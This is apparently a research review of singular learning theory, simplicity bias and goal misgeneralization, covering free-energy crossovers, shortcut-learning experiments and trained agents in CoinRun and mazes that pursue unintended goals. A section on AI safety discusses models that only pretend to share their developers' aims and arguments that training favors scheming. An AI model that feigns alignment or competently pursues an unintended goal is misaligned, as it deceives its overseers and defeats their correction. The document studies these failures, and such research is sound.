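The term *n*L penalizes a poor fit to the data and grows in proportion to the number of examples, while λ log *n* penalizes complexity. After *n* examples, only parameter settings with a loss within about 1/*n* of the best one still have much weight. Their volume is proportional to (1/*n*)^λ, whose negative logarithm is λ log *n*. So this volume, unlike the one in the simplest form of the volume hypothesis, keeps shrinking as data accumulate, and it shrinks fastest around complex solutions. The full formula also contains a term that grows only as log log *n* and others that stay roughly constant, including one for how much probability the prior gave to the region.

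### When the more accurate solution takes over

Suppose a simple solution has loss L₁ and coefficient λ₁, and a more complex one has a lower loss L₂ and a higher coefficient λ₂. Their free energies are equal when *n*L₁ + λ₁ log *n* = *n*L₂ + λ₂ log *n*, which we can rearrange as

*n* / log *n* = (λ₂ − λ₁) / (L₁ − L₂)

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) uses this equation to find the critical sample size, above which the learner prefers the complex solution to the simple one.

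Suppose the coefficients differ by 10 and the losses by 0.01. The right-hand side is then 1,000 and, with natural logarithms, the preference switches at *n* of about 9,100. The switch is abrupt. At 8,000 examples, the formula makes the simple solution about 19,000 times as probable as the complex one, and at 10,000 it makes the complex one about 2,700 times as probable as the simple one. If the losses differ by only 0.001, the switch comes at about 117,000 examples.

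In the warehouse, the difference in loss depends on how often the bay door is grey. Suppose that "go to yellow" is the simpler rule and that following it adds one unit of loss whenever the bay door is grey. The difference in loss is then 0.01 if the door is grey in one episode out of 100, and 0.001 if it is grey in one out of 1,000. When grey bay doors become ten times rarer, it takes about 13 times as many episodes before going to the bay becomes the preferred solution. It also takes more grey doors, about 117 instead of 91, because the complexity term grows even in episodes where the bay door is yellow. A firm that collected exactly ten times as much data would therefore still get a cart that goes to yellow.

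If the bay door is never grey, the two rules have equal losses, and more data never changes which one is preferred. Extra episodes with a yellow bay door would only make a Bayesian learner more confident in the yellow rule. The odds in favor of the simpler rule grow as *n*¹⁰, so ten times as much data makes them ten billion times larger. If "go to the bay" had the lower coefficient, the same calculation would favor it, so the formula doesn't guarantee that the simpler rule is the wrong one.

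### Tests on small networks

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The network had 18 parameters and compressed six inputs into two numbers, with only one input active at a time. Each input has two weights, which we can plot as a point in a plane, and in the main solutions these points form regular polygons. A hexagon represents all six inputs and has a loss of 0.048, while a pentagon leaves out one input and has a higher loss of 0.069. In the hexagon, only the angle of the whole figure can vary, so λ is 17/2, or 8.5. In the pentagon, the omitted input's two weights and its bias, a number added to its output, can also vary, which lowers λ to 7.

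With these figures, the two main terms of the formula predict a change from pentagon to hexagon at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues also estimated the constant terms from the prior, which raised the prediction to 601. When they sampled from the Bayesian posterior, using ten datasets for each value of *n*, the change occurred between 600 and 700. The theory predicted the change accurately, but this result concerns Bayesian learning and required the constant terms, which the short formula omits.

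They also trained the network with SGD on 1,000 examples, starting near a square. The loss often stayed level and then dropped suddenly, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. Some runs went from a square to a pentagon. None went from a pentagon to a hexagon, although with 1,000 examples the formula favors the hexagon over the pentagon by about 1,700 to 1. Chen and colleagues point out that when two solutions are far apart or separated by a region of high loss, SGD may be unable to make a change that Bayesian learning would make. They propose only that every change between solutions under SGD has a Bayesian counterpart, not that the reverse is true. Their calculations supported this for most of the changes they saw and were inconclusive for two.

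Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, trained transformers with 2.65 million parameters on sequences of inputs and outputs. Each sequence followed a hidden linear rule from a fixed set, and the model had to predict each output from the examples before it. A model could use ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any linear rule, or memorize the set and work out which rule was in use. Memorization is more accurate in training but fails on new rules.

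Carroll and colleagues used the formula, with training time in place of the number of examples, to predict how training would change as they enlarged the set of rules. With few rules, memorizing them is both accurate and simple, so the model should go straight to memorization. With more rules, memorization becomes more complex than ridge regression, so the model should approach ridge regression first and switch to memorization later. With very many rules, memorization is only slightly more accurate than ridge regression, so training should end before the model switches.

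The results followed this pattern. With 16 to 128 rules, the models' error on new rules fell toward that of ridge regression, then rose again as they memorized. With 362 or more, they stayed close to ridge regression. The estimated λ of the memorizing models also increased with the number of rules, and it passed that of the ridge models at about the number where this detour toward ridge regression began. This is good evidence for the explanation because the estimates of λ did not depend on the models' error on new rules. But the estimates unexpectedly stopped increasing once there were more than 32 rules. The formula also implies that every model should eventually memorize, however many rules there are. Carroll and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models that never memorized lacked capacity or training time, or whether SGD differs from Bayesian learning here.

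Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked λ during the training of a language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimate of λ leveled off, then looked for matching changes in the model. By step 900, the model was predicting each word or word fragment from the one before it. By step 6,500, it had learned common sequences of three or four. Between steps 6,500 and 17,000, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts what followed it. They found no important change in the last stage.

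The estimate also fell at times, including between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the induction circuit was forming. In a regression model with 50,000 parameters, it fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, as many weights shrank to zero and the model got worse at handling unusually large inputs. A fall in λ at constant loss lowers the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues say no theory yet fully accounts for these stages. They also haven't shown that changes in λ cause changes in behavior. In grokking, a network first memorizes its training data and much later finds a simpler general solution. Carroll and colleagues note a similar difficulty there, because the two main terms of the formula explain only changes toward greater complexity.

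### Estimating the coefficient

For most networks nobody can calculate λ exactly, so Lau and colleagues estimate it by disturbing a trained network and measuring how much its loss rises:

λ ≈ *n*β × (average loss nearby − loss of the trained network)

β equals 1/log *n*. The average comes from a random walk through parameter space that combines SGD steps with added noise and a pull back toward the starting point. The walk spends time at a point in proportion to e^(−*n*β × extra loss), while the volume available within ε of the lowest loss is proportional to ε^λ. Together these make the average extra loss λ/(*n*β), so multiplying by *n*β recovers λ.

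Deep linear networks are an exception, because Miki Aoyagi has worked out their true coefficients. Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched those values in networks with up to 100 million parameters. The researchers also applied the method to an image classifier, where higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images, even when the training loss had reached zero. Since nobody knows the true values for such a network, they recommend using the estimates only to compare similar networks.

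Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that the ordinary version of the random walk is sensitive to its step size. In deep linear networks, the step sizes that gave the right average also made many runs diverge, and the method consistently underestimated λ for the simplest solutions. In a small language model, it could return plausible but wrong values without warning. A version that adjusts the step for each parameter worked over a wider range and failed obviously when the step was too large. No theorem guarantees that either version converges, and the usual proofs rely on assumptions that are false even for deep linear networks. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) gives an exact method, but only for models with two parameters.

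These errors matter more for the crossover calculation than for the experiments on training stages. We can tell that λ has risen as long as the estimates are in the right order, but to predict when a learner will change from one solution to another, we need the size of the difference. If the difference in the warehouse example were 20 instead of 10, the change would come at about 19,800 episodes instead of 9,100.

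### The case for using the theory in AI safety

Hoogland begins with the problem that models can behave identically in training but differently after deployment. Hoogland's classic example is a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims. Hoogland also observes that developers align language models using ordinary training methods with different data, such as human preferences instead of internet text. Aligning a model therefore largely means choosing its data, so developers need a theory of what each choice will produce.

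Singular learning theory might help researchers distinguish an honest model from one that is pretending by measuring the loss around it, since a network's internal structure affects that loss, as the dead unit does. It might also help them learn which data lead to which changes during training, so that they could alter the data to prevent unwanted changes. Hoogland's most ambitious hope is to specify a model's values in advance and work backward to the training data, as materials scientists do with some properties of materials. So far, researchers have used the measurements to identify much simpler things, such as the induction circuit in a small language model.

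In AXRP's *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, a mathematician who co-wrote all three studies of small networks, discusses how this research could help with alignment. In their paper on regression, Murfet, Carroll and their co-authors argue that a network's internal structure determines how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, and therefore how safe it is. They think understanding how that structure develops is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

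### Bayesian learning and SGD

The formula includes the loss, the learning coefficient and the number of examples, but not the optimizer. The four-cue cart went to the closet when trained with gradient descent and to the bay when trained with sign descent. The data and parameters were the same, so a formula that leaves out the optimizer can't predict both results. SGD can also move from one solution to another over many passes through the same 1,000 examples, while *n* stays fixed. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, which Murfet co-wrote, calls the connection between the theory and SGD a conjecture.

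Joar Skalse's objection in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) would apply even if SGD were perfectly Bayesian. Skalse argues that the theory doesn't explain why neural networks generalize, because it largely leaves out which functions their parameters produce. The learning coefficient measures complexity relative to a particular model, so a strange model can make a strange function "simple." For example, a model that outputs (17 + *c*³)*x* has a λ of 1/6 when the correct slope is 17 and 1/2 when it is anything else, including 0. Skalse's own example is a machine with 15 parameters that learns polynomials. In the comments, a defender of the theory accepts that it doesn't yet explain why neural networks in particular generalize well, and says it is mainly valuable for understanding sudden changes during training. Skalse agrees that it will probably be useful for that. Both also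 expect λ to correlate with ordinary simplicity in real networks, but the theorems don't imply this.

Another difficulty, which Dmitry Vaintrob raises in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, is that the formula becomes exact only as the amount of data goes to infinity, and its error at realistic amounts could be enormous in a network with very many parameters. The autoencoder gives this worry some support, since the constant terms moved the predicted change in preferred solution from 445 examples to 601 in a model with only 18 parameters.

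Hoogland concedes that replacing SGD with Bayesian learning leaves a gap between the theory and actual training, but argues that SGD is too complicated to analyze directly. Hoogland therefore recommends deriving predictions from the idealized Bayesian learner and testing them on networks trained with SGD. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning* applies the same method to agents in a small gridworld.

This is a reasonable way to study a process that nobody can solve exactly, and the regression experiment shows that it can produce testable predictions. But the successful predictions about SGD concern the order in which solutions appear, and none of the three studies predicted the training step at which a network would change. The autoencoder that remained a pentagon shows that SGD can keep a solution long after a Bayesian learner would have left it. We can therefore expect a simple rule to last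 longer when counterexamples are rarer, but the figures of 9,100 and 117,000 episodes apply only to a Bayesian cart. Calculating such figures for a future AI would also require the learning coefficient of each goal it might learn, which researchers can estimate only from a network that has already learned that goal.

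## Whether the simplest rule is the intended one

A network can keep a simple rule instead of a more accurate one when counterexamples are rare, so it matters which of the rules that fit the data is simplest. Researchers have studied this by training networks on data in which several cues each predict the right answer, then separating the cues to see which ones the networks had learned.

### Networks that follow only one cue

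In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Harshay Shah and colleagues give the example of a classifier that has to tell white swans from bears. It can get most pictures right by color alone, but it will fail on polar bears. Shape is a better guide but requires a more complicated boundary between the two classes. Shah and colleagues built datasets in which they could control each cue's complexity, which they measured by the fewest straight pieces a boundary needs to make full use of the cue. For their linear cue, negative examples have values between −1 and −0.1 and positive ones between 0.1 and 1, so a single cut separates them. For a 5-slab cue, the two classes alternate in five bands, so a classifier needs four cuts.

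To find out which cue a trained network relied on, Shah and colleagues shuffled that cue's values among the test examples, which broke its connection to the label. Shuffling the linear cue reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all the 5-slab cues together made no difference. The result was the same with one linear cue and 249 complex ones. When the linear cue was removed, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the complex cues.

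Networks trained on pictures behaved the same way. Each picture combined either a handwritten 0 with a photograph of a car or a handwritten 1 with a photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit, although one of them reached 95.4% accuracy when it had to classify the photographs alone. These networks don't follow the maximum-margin rule that holds for linear classifiers, since a network that used every cue would have a wider margin. Shah and colleagues also proved that training a network with one hidden layer can produce large weights on a linear cue while hardly changing those on a 3-slab cue.

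*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) qualifies the result for pictures. It ranks the components of what a network has learned by their strength, and finds from the top-ranked components that networks generally do pick up information from the photographs. If so, a network can contain information about a cue without using it in its decisions, and later training might lead the network to use it.

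A network may rely on a simple cue even when a complex one is more accurate. In another of Shah and colleagues' datasets, 10% of the linear cue's values carried no information, so it could predict only 95% of the labels, while each 7-slab cue could predict them all. The networks still relied on the linear cue and got about 95% of new examples right. They got more than 98% of the training examples right, so they must have memorized many of those the linear cue couldn't predict. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) reports a similar preference in networks that classify images of textures. They relied on a few low-frequency cues, which change gradually across the image, although the high-frequency cues in the fine detail predicted the label better.

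### How more data changes the rule

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use data compression to predict when a network will give up a simple cue for a more accurate one. Suppose we want to send someone the labels of N examples, and they already have the inputs. We can send a rule for predicting the labels, followed by whatever extra information they need to recover the labels exactly. The total length in bits is

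length = L(rule) + N × (average extra bits per label)

If the rule gives the correct label a probability of p, that label takes −log₂ p extra bits. A simple rule is short but may leave a lot to correct. A more complex rule gives a shorter total once N exceeds

(L₂ − L₁) / (bits saved per example)

The hypothesis is that a network trained on N examples learns the rule with the shortest total.

Suppose that in the warehouse, "go to the bay" takes 1,000 more bits to describe than "go to yellow," and each grey bay door adds 10 bits to the yellow rule's total. The bay rule becomes the better choice after 100 grey doors, whether the cart meets them in 10,000 episodes or in 100,000. The penalty for complexity is fixed here, unlike in Watanabe's formula, so the number of grey doors needed doesn't rise as they become rarer.

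The compression account also fits Shah and colleagues' results. When every cue predicts the label perfectly, a complex cue saves no bits beyond those a simple cue already saves, so a network should never switch to it. In the noisy dataset, the linear cue determines the label for 90% of the examples and gives no information about the rest, so a complex cue saves only 0.1 bits per example. Without the linear cue, it would save a full bit. A network should therefore need about ten times as much data to learn the complex cue when the linear one is present. This may be why the training set was large enough for the networks to learn the complex cues alone but not alongside the linear one.

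More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. Marty and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was above or below 5. The digit's color also predicted the answer, though usually less well. Networks used color when they had few examples and the digit when they had more. In a second version, a column of pixels at the edge contained one of a set of random watermarks. These predicted the answer very well, but a network had to memorize them one by one. As the data increased, networks came to rely on the digit and then switched to the watermarks. A developer who wanted the network to read digits would have done best with an intermediate amount of data, because the intended rule was neither the simplest nor the most accurate.

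To predict these changes, Marty and colleagues first had to measure L for each rule. They shuffled every cue except one and trained new networks on larger and larger portions of the data. They then added up the extra bits that the partly trained networks needed for the examples that came next:

L ≈ Σᵢ [log₂ p_N(yᵢ | xᵢ) − log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here pᵢ is the prediction of a network trained only on the examples before the i-th, and p_N is the prediction of the fully trained network. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples.

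When Marty and colleagues then varied the reliability of the cues and the number of watermarks, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. This is good evidence for the account, because the predictions used measurements from networks trained on one cue at a time, while the observed switches came from networks trained on all the cues together. However, the networks switched gradually, and the theory predicts a sudden change because it considers only rules that use a single cue. Real tasks also contain many partly reliable cues that a network can combine.

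### Different networks, different simple rules

How many examples it takes to learn a rule depends on the network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared small transformers with multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer connects fully to the next. The task was parity, in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input's bits has an odd or even number of ones. Longer inputs make the rule harder to learn, and random errors in the labels make it less reliable, so Paren could vary difficulty and reliability separately.

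The transformers and MLPs both learned a 16-bit parity perfectly from 8,000 examples, about an eighth of the 65,536 possible inputs. Many other functions fit those examples, including one that memorizes them, so both kinds of network must favor parity. When Paren added errors to the labels, the transformers tolerated them better, while the MLPs were better at learning longer parities.

In another experiment, five easy cues each agreed with the label 60% of the time and one harder cue always did. If the easy cues' errors are independent, a majority vote among them is right about 68% of the time. With 8,000 examples, the MLPs and transformers both fitted nearly all the training data but usually failed to use the harder cue when it was 10 bits or longer, so they must have memorized many of the examples. Paren then supplied new examples at every step, which made memorization impossible. The MLPs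 improved, but the transformers often did worse.

The compression account doesn't predict this, because more data should make the perfect cue more worthwhile. The transformers needed more training time. On a single 18-bit parity, with the number of training steps fixed, a transformer reached 75.7% accuracy on new inputs when it had 8,000 training examples and 50.1% when it had 80,000. It got only 50.6% of the larger training set right, so it had not begun to fit the data. With ten times as many steps, it learned the rule perfectly from the same 80,000 examples. So if training ends too soon, a network may not learn the rule that best compresses its data. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs and different training settings, so we can't attribute all the differences in their results to architecture.

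Some rules that are simple to describe are hard for a transformer to learn. Teney and colleagues trained a standard transformer to copy sequences of up to ten symbols, and it failed completely on longer ones. Changing how it represented positions helped, and tuning its non-linearities helped further, but neither solved the problem. The gains from tuning were smaller on English text and computer code than on tasks like copying, but they carried over between datasets much better. The standard transformer therefore seems reasonably well suited to language but poorly suited to exact procedures.

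The best strength of simplicity bias also varies among tasks that use the same kind of data. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) adjusted the bias of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and then fine-tuned it in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*. A stronger bias helped the model classify images unlike its training data, while a weaker one helped it resist images altered to fool it.

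### Simple in which language?

The Kolmogorov complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program for it, so it depends on the programming language. Suppose a language has the words "yellow" and "match," and a door matches if it is both yellow and the loading bay, or neither. "Go to yellow" is then short, but "go to the bay" has to be written as "go to the door that is yellow if it matches and not yellow if it doesn't." In a language with the words "bay" and "match," the bay rule is the shorter one. "Match" may seem an odd basic word, but the definition of Kolmogorov complexity allows it, and a network's internal features need not correspond to our words.

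The usual answer is that, by the invariance theorem, changing the language changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that this constant can be as large as we like. It hardly affects the complexity per symbol of a very long sequence, but it can matter a lot for a particular rule. If two goals differ by 20 bits and the translation program is 1,000 bits long, the theorem doesn't determine which goal is simpler. If each extra bit halved a goal's probability, as in the simplest form of the bias measured in random networks, those 20 bits would make one goal about a million times as likely as the other.

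Sterkenburg also observes that any method of prediction favors simplicity under some description, because every set of probabilities defines a code that gives more likely outcomes shorter descriptions. If seven training runs in eight produced a yellow-seeking cart, we could use a code that gives yellow about 0.2 bits and the bay 3 bits, and conclude that training favors simple goals. We could reach the same conclusion if seven in eight produced a bay-seeking cart, by swapping the two code lengths.

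Sterkenburg applies this criticism to *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. The paper describes random networks' bias toward functions that compress well under a Lempel-Ziv algorithm, and links it to Solomonoff induction, an idealized method that gives higher probability to sequences with shorter programs. Sterkenburg accepts that the match with a popular compression algorithm is interesting, but denies that it shows a universal preference for simplicity. In this view, researchers have found one bias and still need to work out which kinds of data it suits.

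Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, object to using simplicity to explain why networks generalize well even when they fit their training data perfectly. In classical learning theory, there is a proof that if a learner chooses from a sufficiently limited class of functions, its accuracy on the training data is probably a good guide to its accuracy on new data. The proof depends on how flexible the class is, so it applies equally to a small class of complicated functions. It doesn't apply to the class of functions sin(αx), which has only one adjustable number but is too flexible. According to recent explanations of deep learning, training instead selects simple individual functions from an enormous class. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking an individual function's simplicity to good generalization. They argue that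 the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like a familiar principle of method.

They consider several justifications for the assumption but endorse none. The world itself may be simple, or people may collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns. Networks may also suit the statistical structure of particular kinds of data, such as photographs.

This objection matters less for predicting goals than for explaining generalization. To predict a goal, we need to know which rules training favors, not whether those rules are correct. For example, Shah and colleagues' networks followed the digits, although a perfect classifier could have predicted the label just as well from the photographs. The dependence on language is a more serious problem, because we need to know which rule will be simple for the network.

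### Measures that disagree

In practice, researchers use measures of simplicity they can compute. Besides Shah and colleagues' count of straight pieces, Paren lists low frequency, the number of parameters a network needs, and how easily a cue can be read from an untrained network. Paren expects such measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions.

Measures of simplicity bias don't always agree on large image models. Chang and colleagues made one version of CLIP smoother in several steps. An earlier measure, based on how much the output changes along a line between two images, stayed between 0.31 and 0.32. But the model's sensitivity to low frequencies rose from 1.59 to 2.42 times its sensitivity to high ones, indicating a much stronger simplicity bias.

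Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations*, fit polynomials to a network's output along similar lines and measure complexity by the size and degree of the terms. Among CLIP models fine-tuned on a large set of photographs, the less complex ones by this measure had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. Flatter models, which some researchers also regard as simpler, had a larger gap.

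Such disagreements can reverse a prediction about the four-cue cart. By the number of straight pieces, "go to yellow" and "go to the bay" are equally simple, since one cut is enough for either. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) argues that networks first learn the features with the greatest variance in the raw data. Yellow varies between −2 and 2, so its variance is 4, while the three bay marks have a combined variance of 3, so by this measure the cart should go to yellow. If we add up the strengths of the signals instead, the bay has the larger total, 3 to 2. The cart trained by gradient descent goes to yellow and the one trained by sign descent goes to the bay, so the right measure depends on the optimizer.

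### Ranking goals by experiment

We can use a known simplicity bias to predict a goal only if we can rank the candidate goals by the measure of simplicity that the network's training follows. The best reply to the philosophical criticism is that researchers can find this measure by experiment. Marty and colleagues counted how many examples the network needed, so they did not have to decide which programming language was the right one. They also made these counts separately from the behavior they were predicting, so the prediction could have failed.

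The firm could similarly train some of the four-cue carts with only the yellow signal visible and others with only the bay marks. From zero weights, a step of gradient descent raises the score in proportion to 4 for yellow and 3 for the bay, so the yellow carts would learn faster. With sign descent, the figures are 2 and 3, so the bay carts would learn faster. In both cases, when all four cues are present, the carts follow the goal they learn faster on its own.

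To test a language model, researchers would need examples in which helping users and winning their approval require different answers. They could then reward help in one copy of the model and approval in another, and rank the two rules by how many examples each copy needed. Both copies would have to start from the same pretrained model, because Marty and colleagues expect pretraining to make some complex rules much easier to learn. A ranking from an untrained network might be wrong for a pretrained one. People who argue that training favors scheming because schemers have simpler goals also need such a ranking.

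Researchers can make these comparisons only for goals they have already thought of and can separate in the data. Morwani and colleagues explain that earlier studies of simplicity bias used partly artificial images because features had no general, rigorous definition. A goal is harder to define than a feature. The shortcut, compression and parity experiments also all used classifiers, which labeled one input at a time, so the experiments could show which cue a network used but not whether it would pursue a goal.

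## Which goal small trained agents learn

An agent in a video game makes hundreds of moves, whereas a classifier gives one answer per input, so researchers can watch where the agent goes when two goals that coincided in training require different moves. Most of these experiments use simple games and mazes.

### The coin at the end of the level

In the platform game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level, has to get past monsters and lava, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin at the far right. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Koch, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels and then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization, which means that an agent in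 a new situation competently pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

The agent's score understates the failure, because an agent that runs right will hit many coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, compared with 55.5% for a simple program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and dropping right. Armstrong and colleagues think the agent did slightly better only because it was good at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent jumped endlessly against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

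Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The higher the share, the less often the agents ran past the coin to the end. The researchers published these rates only as a graph. A commenter on jbkjr and Langosco's blog post about the same experiments, *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (2021), noted that 2% was enough to cut the rate of this failure to a third, and that agents died or got stuck more often as the share rose. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes another fix, which was to place the training coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level. The agent then went for coins anywhere in the level.

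After the repairs, an agent could still have earned nearly full reward by memorizing the exceptional levels and running right in all the others, or by going for the coin only in the last fifth of a level. The agents learned to go for the coin instead, so once running right no longer earned full reward, training seems to have favored the intended rule over many odder ones that fitted the same levels. This agrees with the compression account, in which every exception makes the wrong rule more complex, but nobody had calculated in advance that 2% would make such a difference.

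Koch and colleagues also explained the original failure after the fact, suggesting that the agent learned to run right because this is simple in terms of its actions. They offer the same explanation for a maze experiment, in which an agent trained with cheese in the top-right corner kept going to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The commenter replied that finding the corner of a maze is much more complicated than moving right. In another maze, an agent trained to find a yellow gem almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Koch and colleagues attribute this to the agent's inductive biases, but they could have said the same if it had chosen the red gem.

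Koch and colleagues' experiment with keys and chests comes closer to a prediction. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and testing had the reverse. In testing, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Matthew Barnett had proposed this environment in 2019 to demonstrate such a failure, before anyone had trained an agent in it. Koch and colleagues use it to illustrate how a drive can persist after it stops being useful, as people's taste for high-calorie food has. The prediction therefore rested more on the analogy with evolution than on any measure of simplicity.

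### A goal or a movement rule

An agent that runs right might be heading for the end of the level or for the wall there, or it might just be moving right. In a 2022 revision of their paper, Koch and colleagues distinguished between these possibilities. The CoinRun network has two outputs, one that chooses actions and one that estimates how much reward remains. Across 950 images, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. The researchers then changed the end wall to let the agent pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right each time, although its estimate of future reward peaked just before the wall.

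The part of the network that chose actions followed the rule "move right," while the part that estimated reward gave the highest value to being at the wall. In 2021 Jacob Hilton, who had studied the internals of a CoinRun agent, commented that it was no doubt best described as trying to get to the end of the level. The test with the permeable wall showed that "move right" predicts its behavior better.

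Koch and colleagues also tried a formal test of whether a path is better explained by an agent with a goal or by a "device". The agent heads for a particular square, with some random moves along the way. The device follows a fixed table that gives one action for each kind of square it might be facing. The test favors whichever explanation makes the path more probable. On a 20 by 20 grid, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced a path leading to the goal's old location. For a path that wandered at random until it met a memorized route, the probability was only 0.07. However, the researchers constructed these paths to imitate trained agents, so the result doesn't show that the test would classify the CoinRun agent as having a goal.

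An agent that only moved right would probably fail this test. If it travels along an open row of the grid to the last square, only one of the 400 possible goals, that last square, makes every step of the path likely. The device needs only one table entry, "if the next square is empty, go right," and a quarter of all possible tables contain it, so the test would favor the device by about 100 to 1. The CoinRun agent is harder to classify because it also times its jumps and avoids monsters.

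### Inside a maze-solving network

Mazes provide better evidence of goals, because an agent can't reach a distant corner by always moving in the same direction. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained on mazes with cheese somewhere in the 5 by 5 block at the top right. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes where the cheese was outside that block and the route to it split from the route to the corner at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, went toward the corner in others, and went to neither in a few.

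Networks trained with the cheese confined to a single square or a 2 by 2 block didn't go for cheese outside the top-right region. Those trained with blocks of 3 by 3 or larger sometimes did, although many of them had never seen cheese far from the corner. As with the coins in the last fifth of the level, a little variation in the object's position during training was enough for the object itself to influence where the agent went.

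Mini and colleagues could partly predict which way the agent would go. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner, many steps from the point where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, or far from that point in a straight line. A statistical model using these three distances correctly predicted the agent's choice in 82.4% of mazes not used to fit it. The effect of straight-line distance is surprising, since only the number of steps would matter to an ideal maze-solver. It suggests that seeing cheese nearby draws the agent toward it.

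Like the warehouse cart, whose score gave some weight to both the bay and the color yellow, this network has two goals, and the layout of the maze determines which is stronger. A theory that predicted only the simplest goal would fit this network badly if that goal were the corner, and would still be wrong in more than a quarter of the mazes if it were the cheese. A better theory would have to predict the relative strength of the two goals.

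The researchers then looked for the goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. In 11 of them, the high values followed the position of the cheese. When Mini and colleagues replaced the values in these 11 channels with those from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the agent's most likely move where the routes split changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When the replacement values came from a maze with the cheese in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. Raising just one of the 32,768 numbers in the 128 channels often sent the agent toward the corresponding part of the maze.

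The agent was harder to redirect to places far from its usual route to the corner. Moving the real cheese also redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese. Subtracting the change in activity that the cheese normally causes made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding the same change didn't make it more likely.

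These experiments are good evidence that the network contains a changeable representation of where to go, which a movement rule alone wouldn't need. But Mini and colleagues found the channels by inspecting a trained network, and no theory of inductive bias had predicted that the network would keep both goals or how strongly each would affect its choices.

### From loss to regret

Watanabe's free energy formula might supply such a prediction, because it weighs how well a solution performs against how complex it is. But the formula applies to a learner that predicts data, while an agent only receives rewards. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, by Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, extends the formula to agents by replacing the loss with regret, which is how much less reward the agent's policy earns on average than the best possible policy. (A policy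 is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.) After *n* episodes, their idealized learner multiplies the weight of each parameter setting *w* by e^(−*n*Gₙ(*w*)), where Gₙ(*w*) is an estimate of that setting's regret.

The estimate is difficult because most of the episodes come from earlier versions of the policy, which behaved differently. Elliott and colleagues correct for this by reweighting each episode:

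Gₙ(*w*) = (1/*n*) Σᵢ [q_w(τᵢ) / q_wᵢ(τᵢ)] g(τᵢ)

Here τᵢ is the *i*-th episode, and g(τᵢ) is how far its reward fell short of the best expected reward from the same starting position. The ratio is the episode's probability under the policy in question divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. An episode of two moves, each with a probability of 0.9 under the policy in question and 0.5 under the policy that produced it, would have a weight of (0.9/0.5)² = 3.24.

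With this change, the free energy near a solution with regret G and learning coefficient λ is again approximately

F ≈ *n*G + λ log *n*

The equation for the crossover between two solutions also keeps its form, with regret in place of loss.

The proof requires that no episode's reward exceed the best expected reward from its starting position. This condition holds when actions have fixed results and the network can represent an optimal policy. It fails when results depend on chance. For example, if the best available option is a gamble that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, its expected reward is 0.5, and every win exceeds that. The proof also requires a limit on how much the regret estimate can vary near a solution. The first condition guarantees this limit for optimal policies, but researchers have to check it separately for policies that are only better than their neighbors.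 Every crossover from a worse policy to a better one involves at least one such policy.

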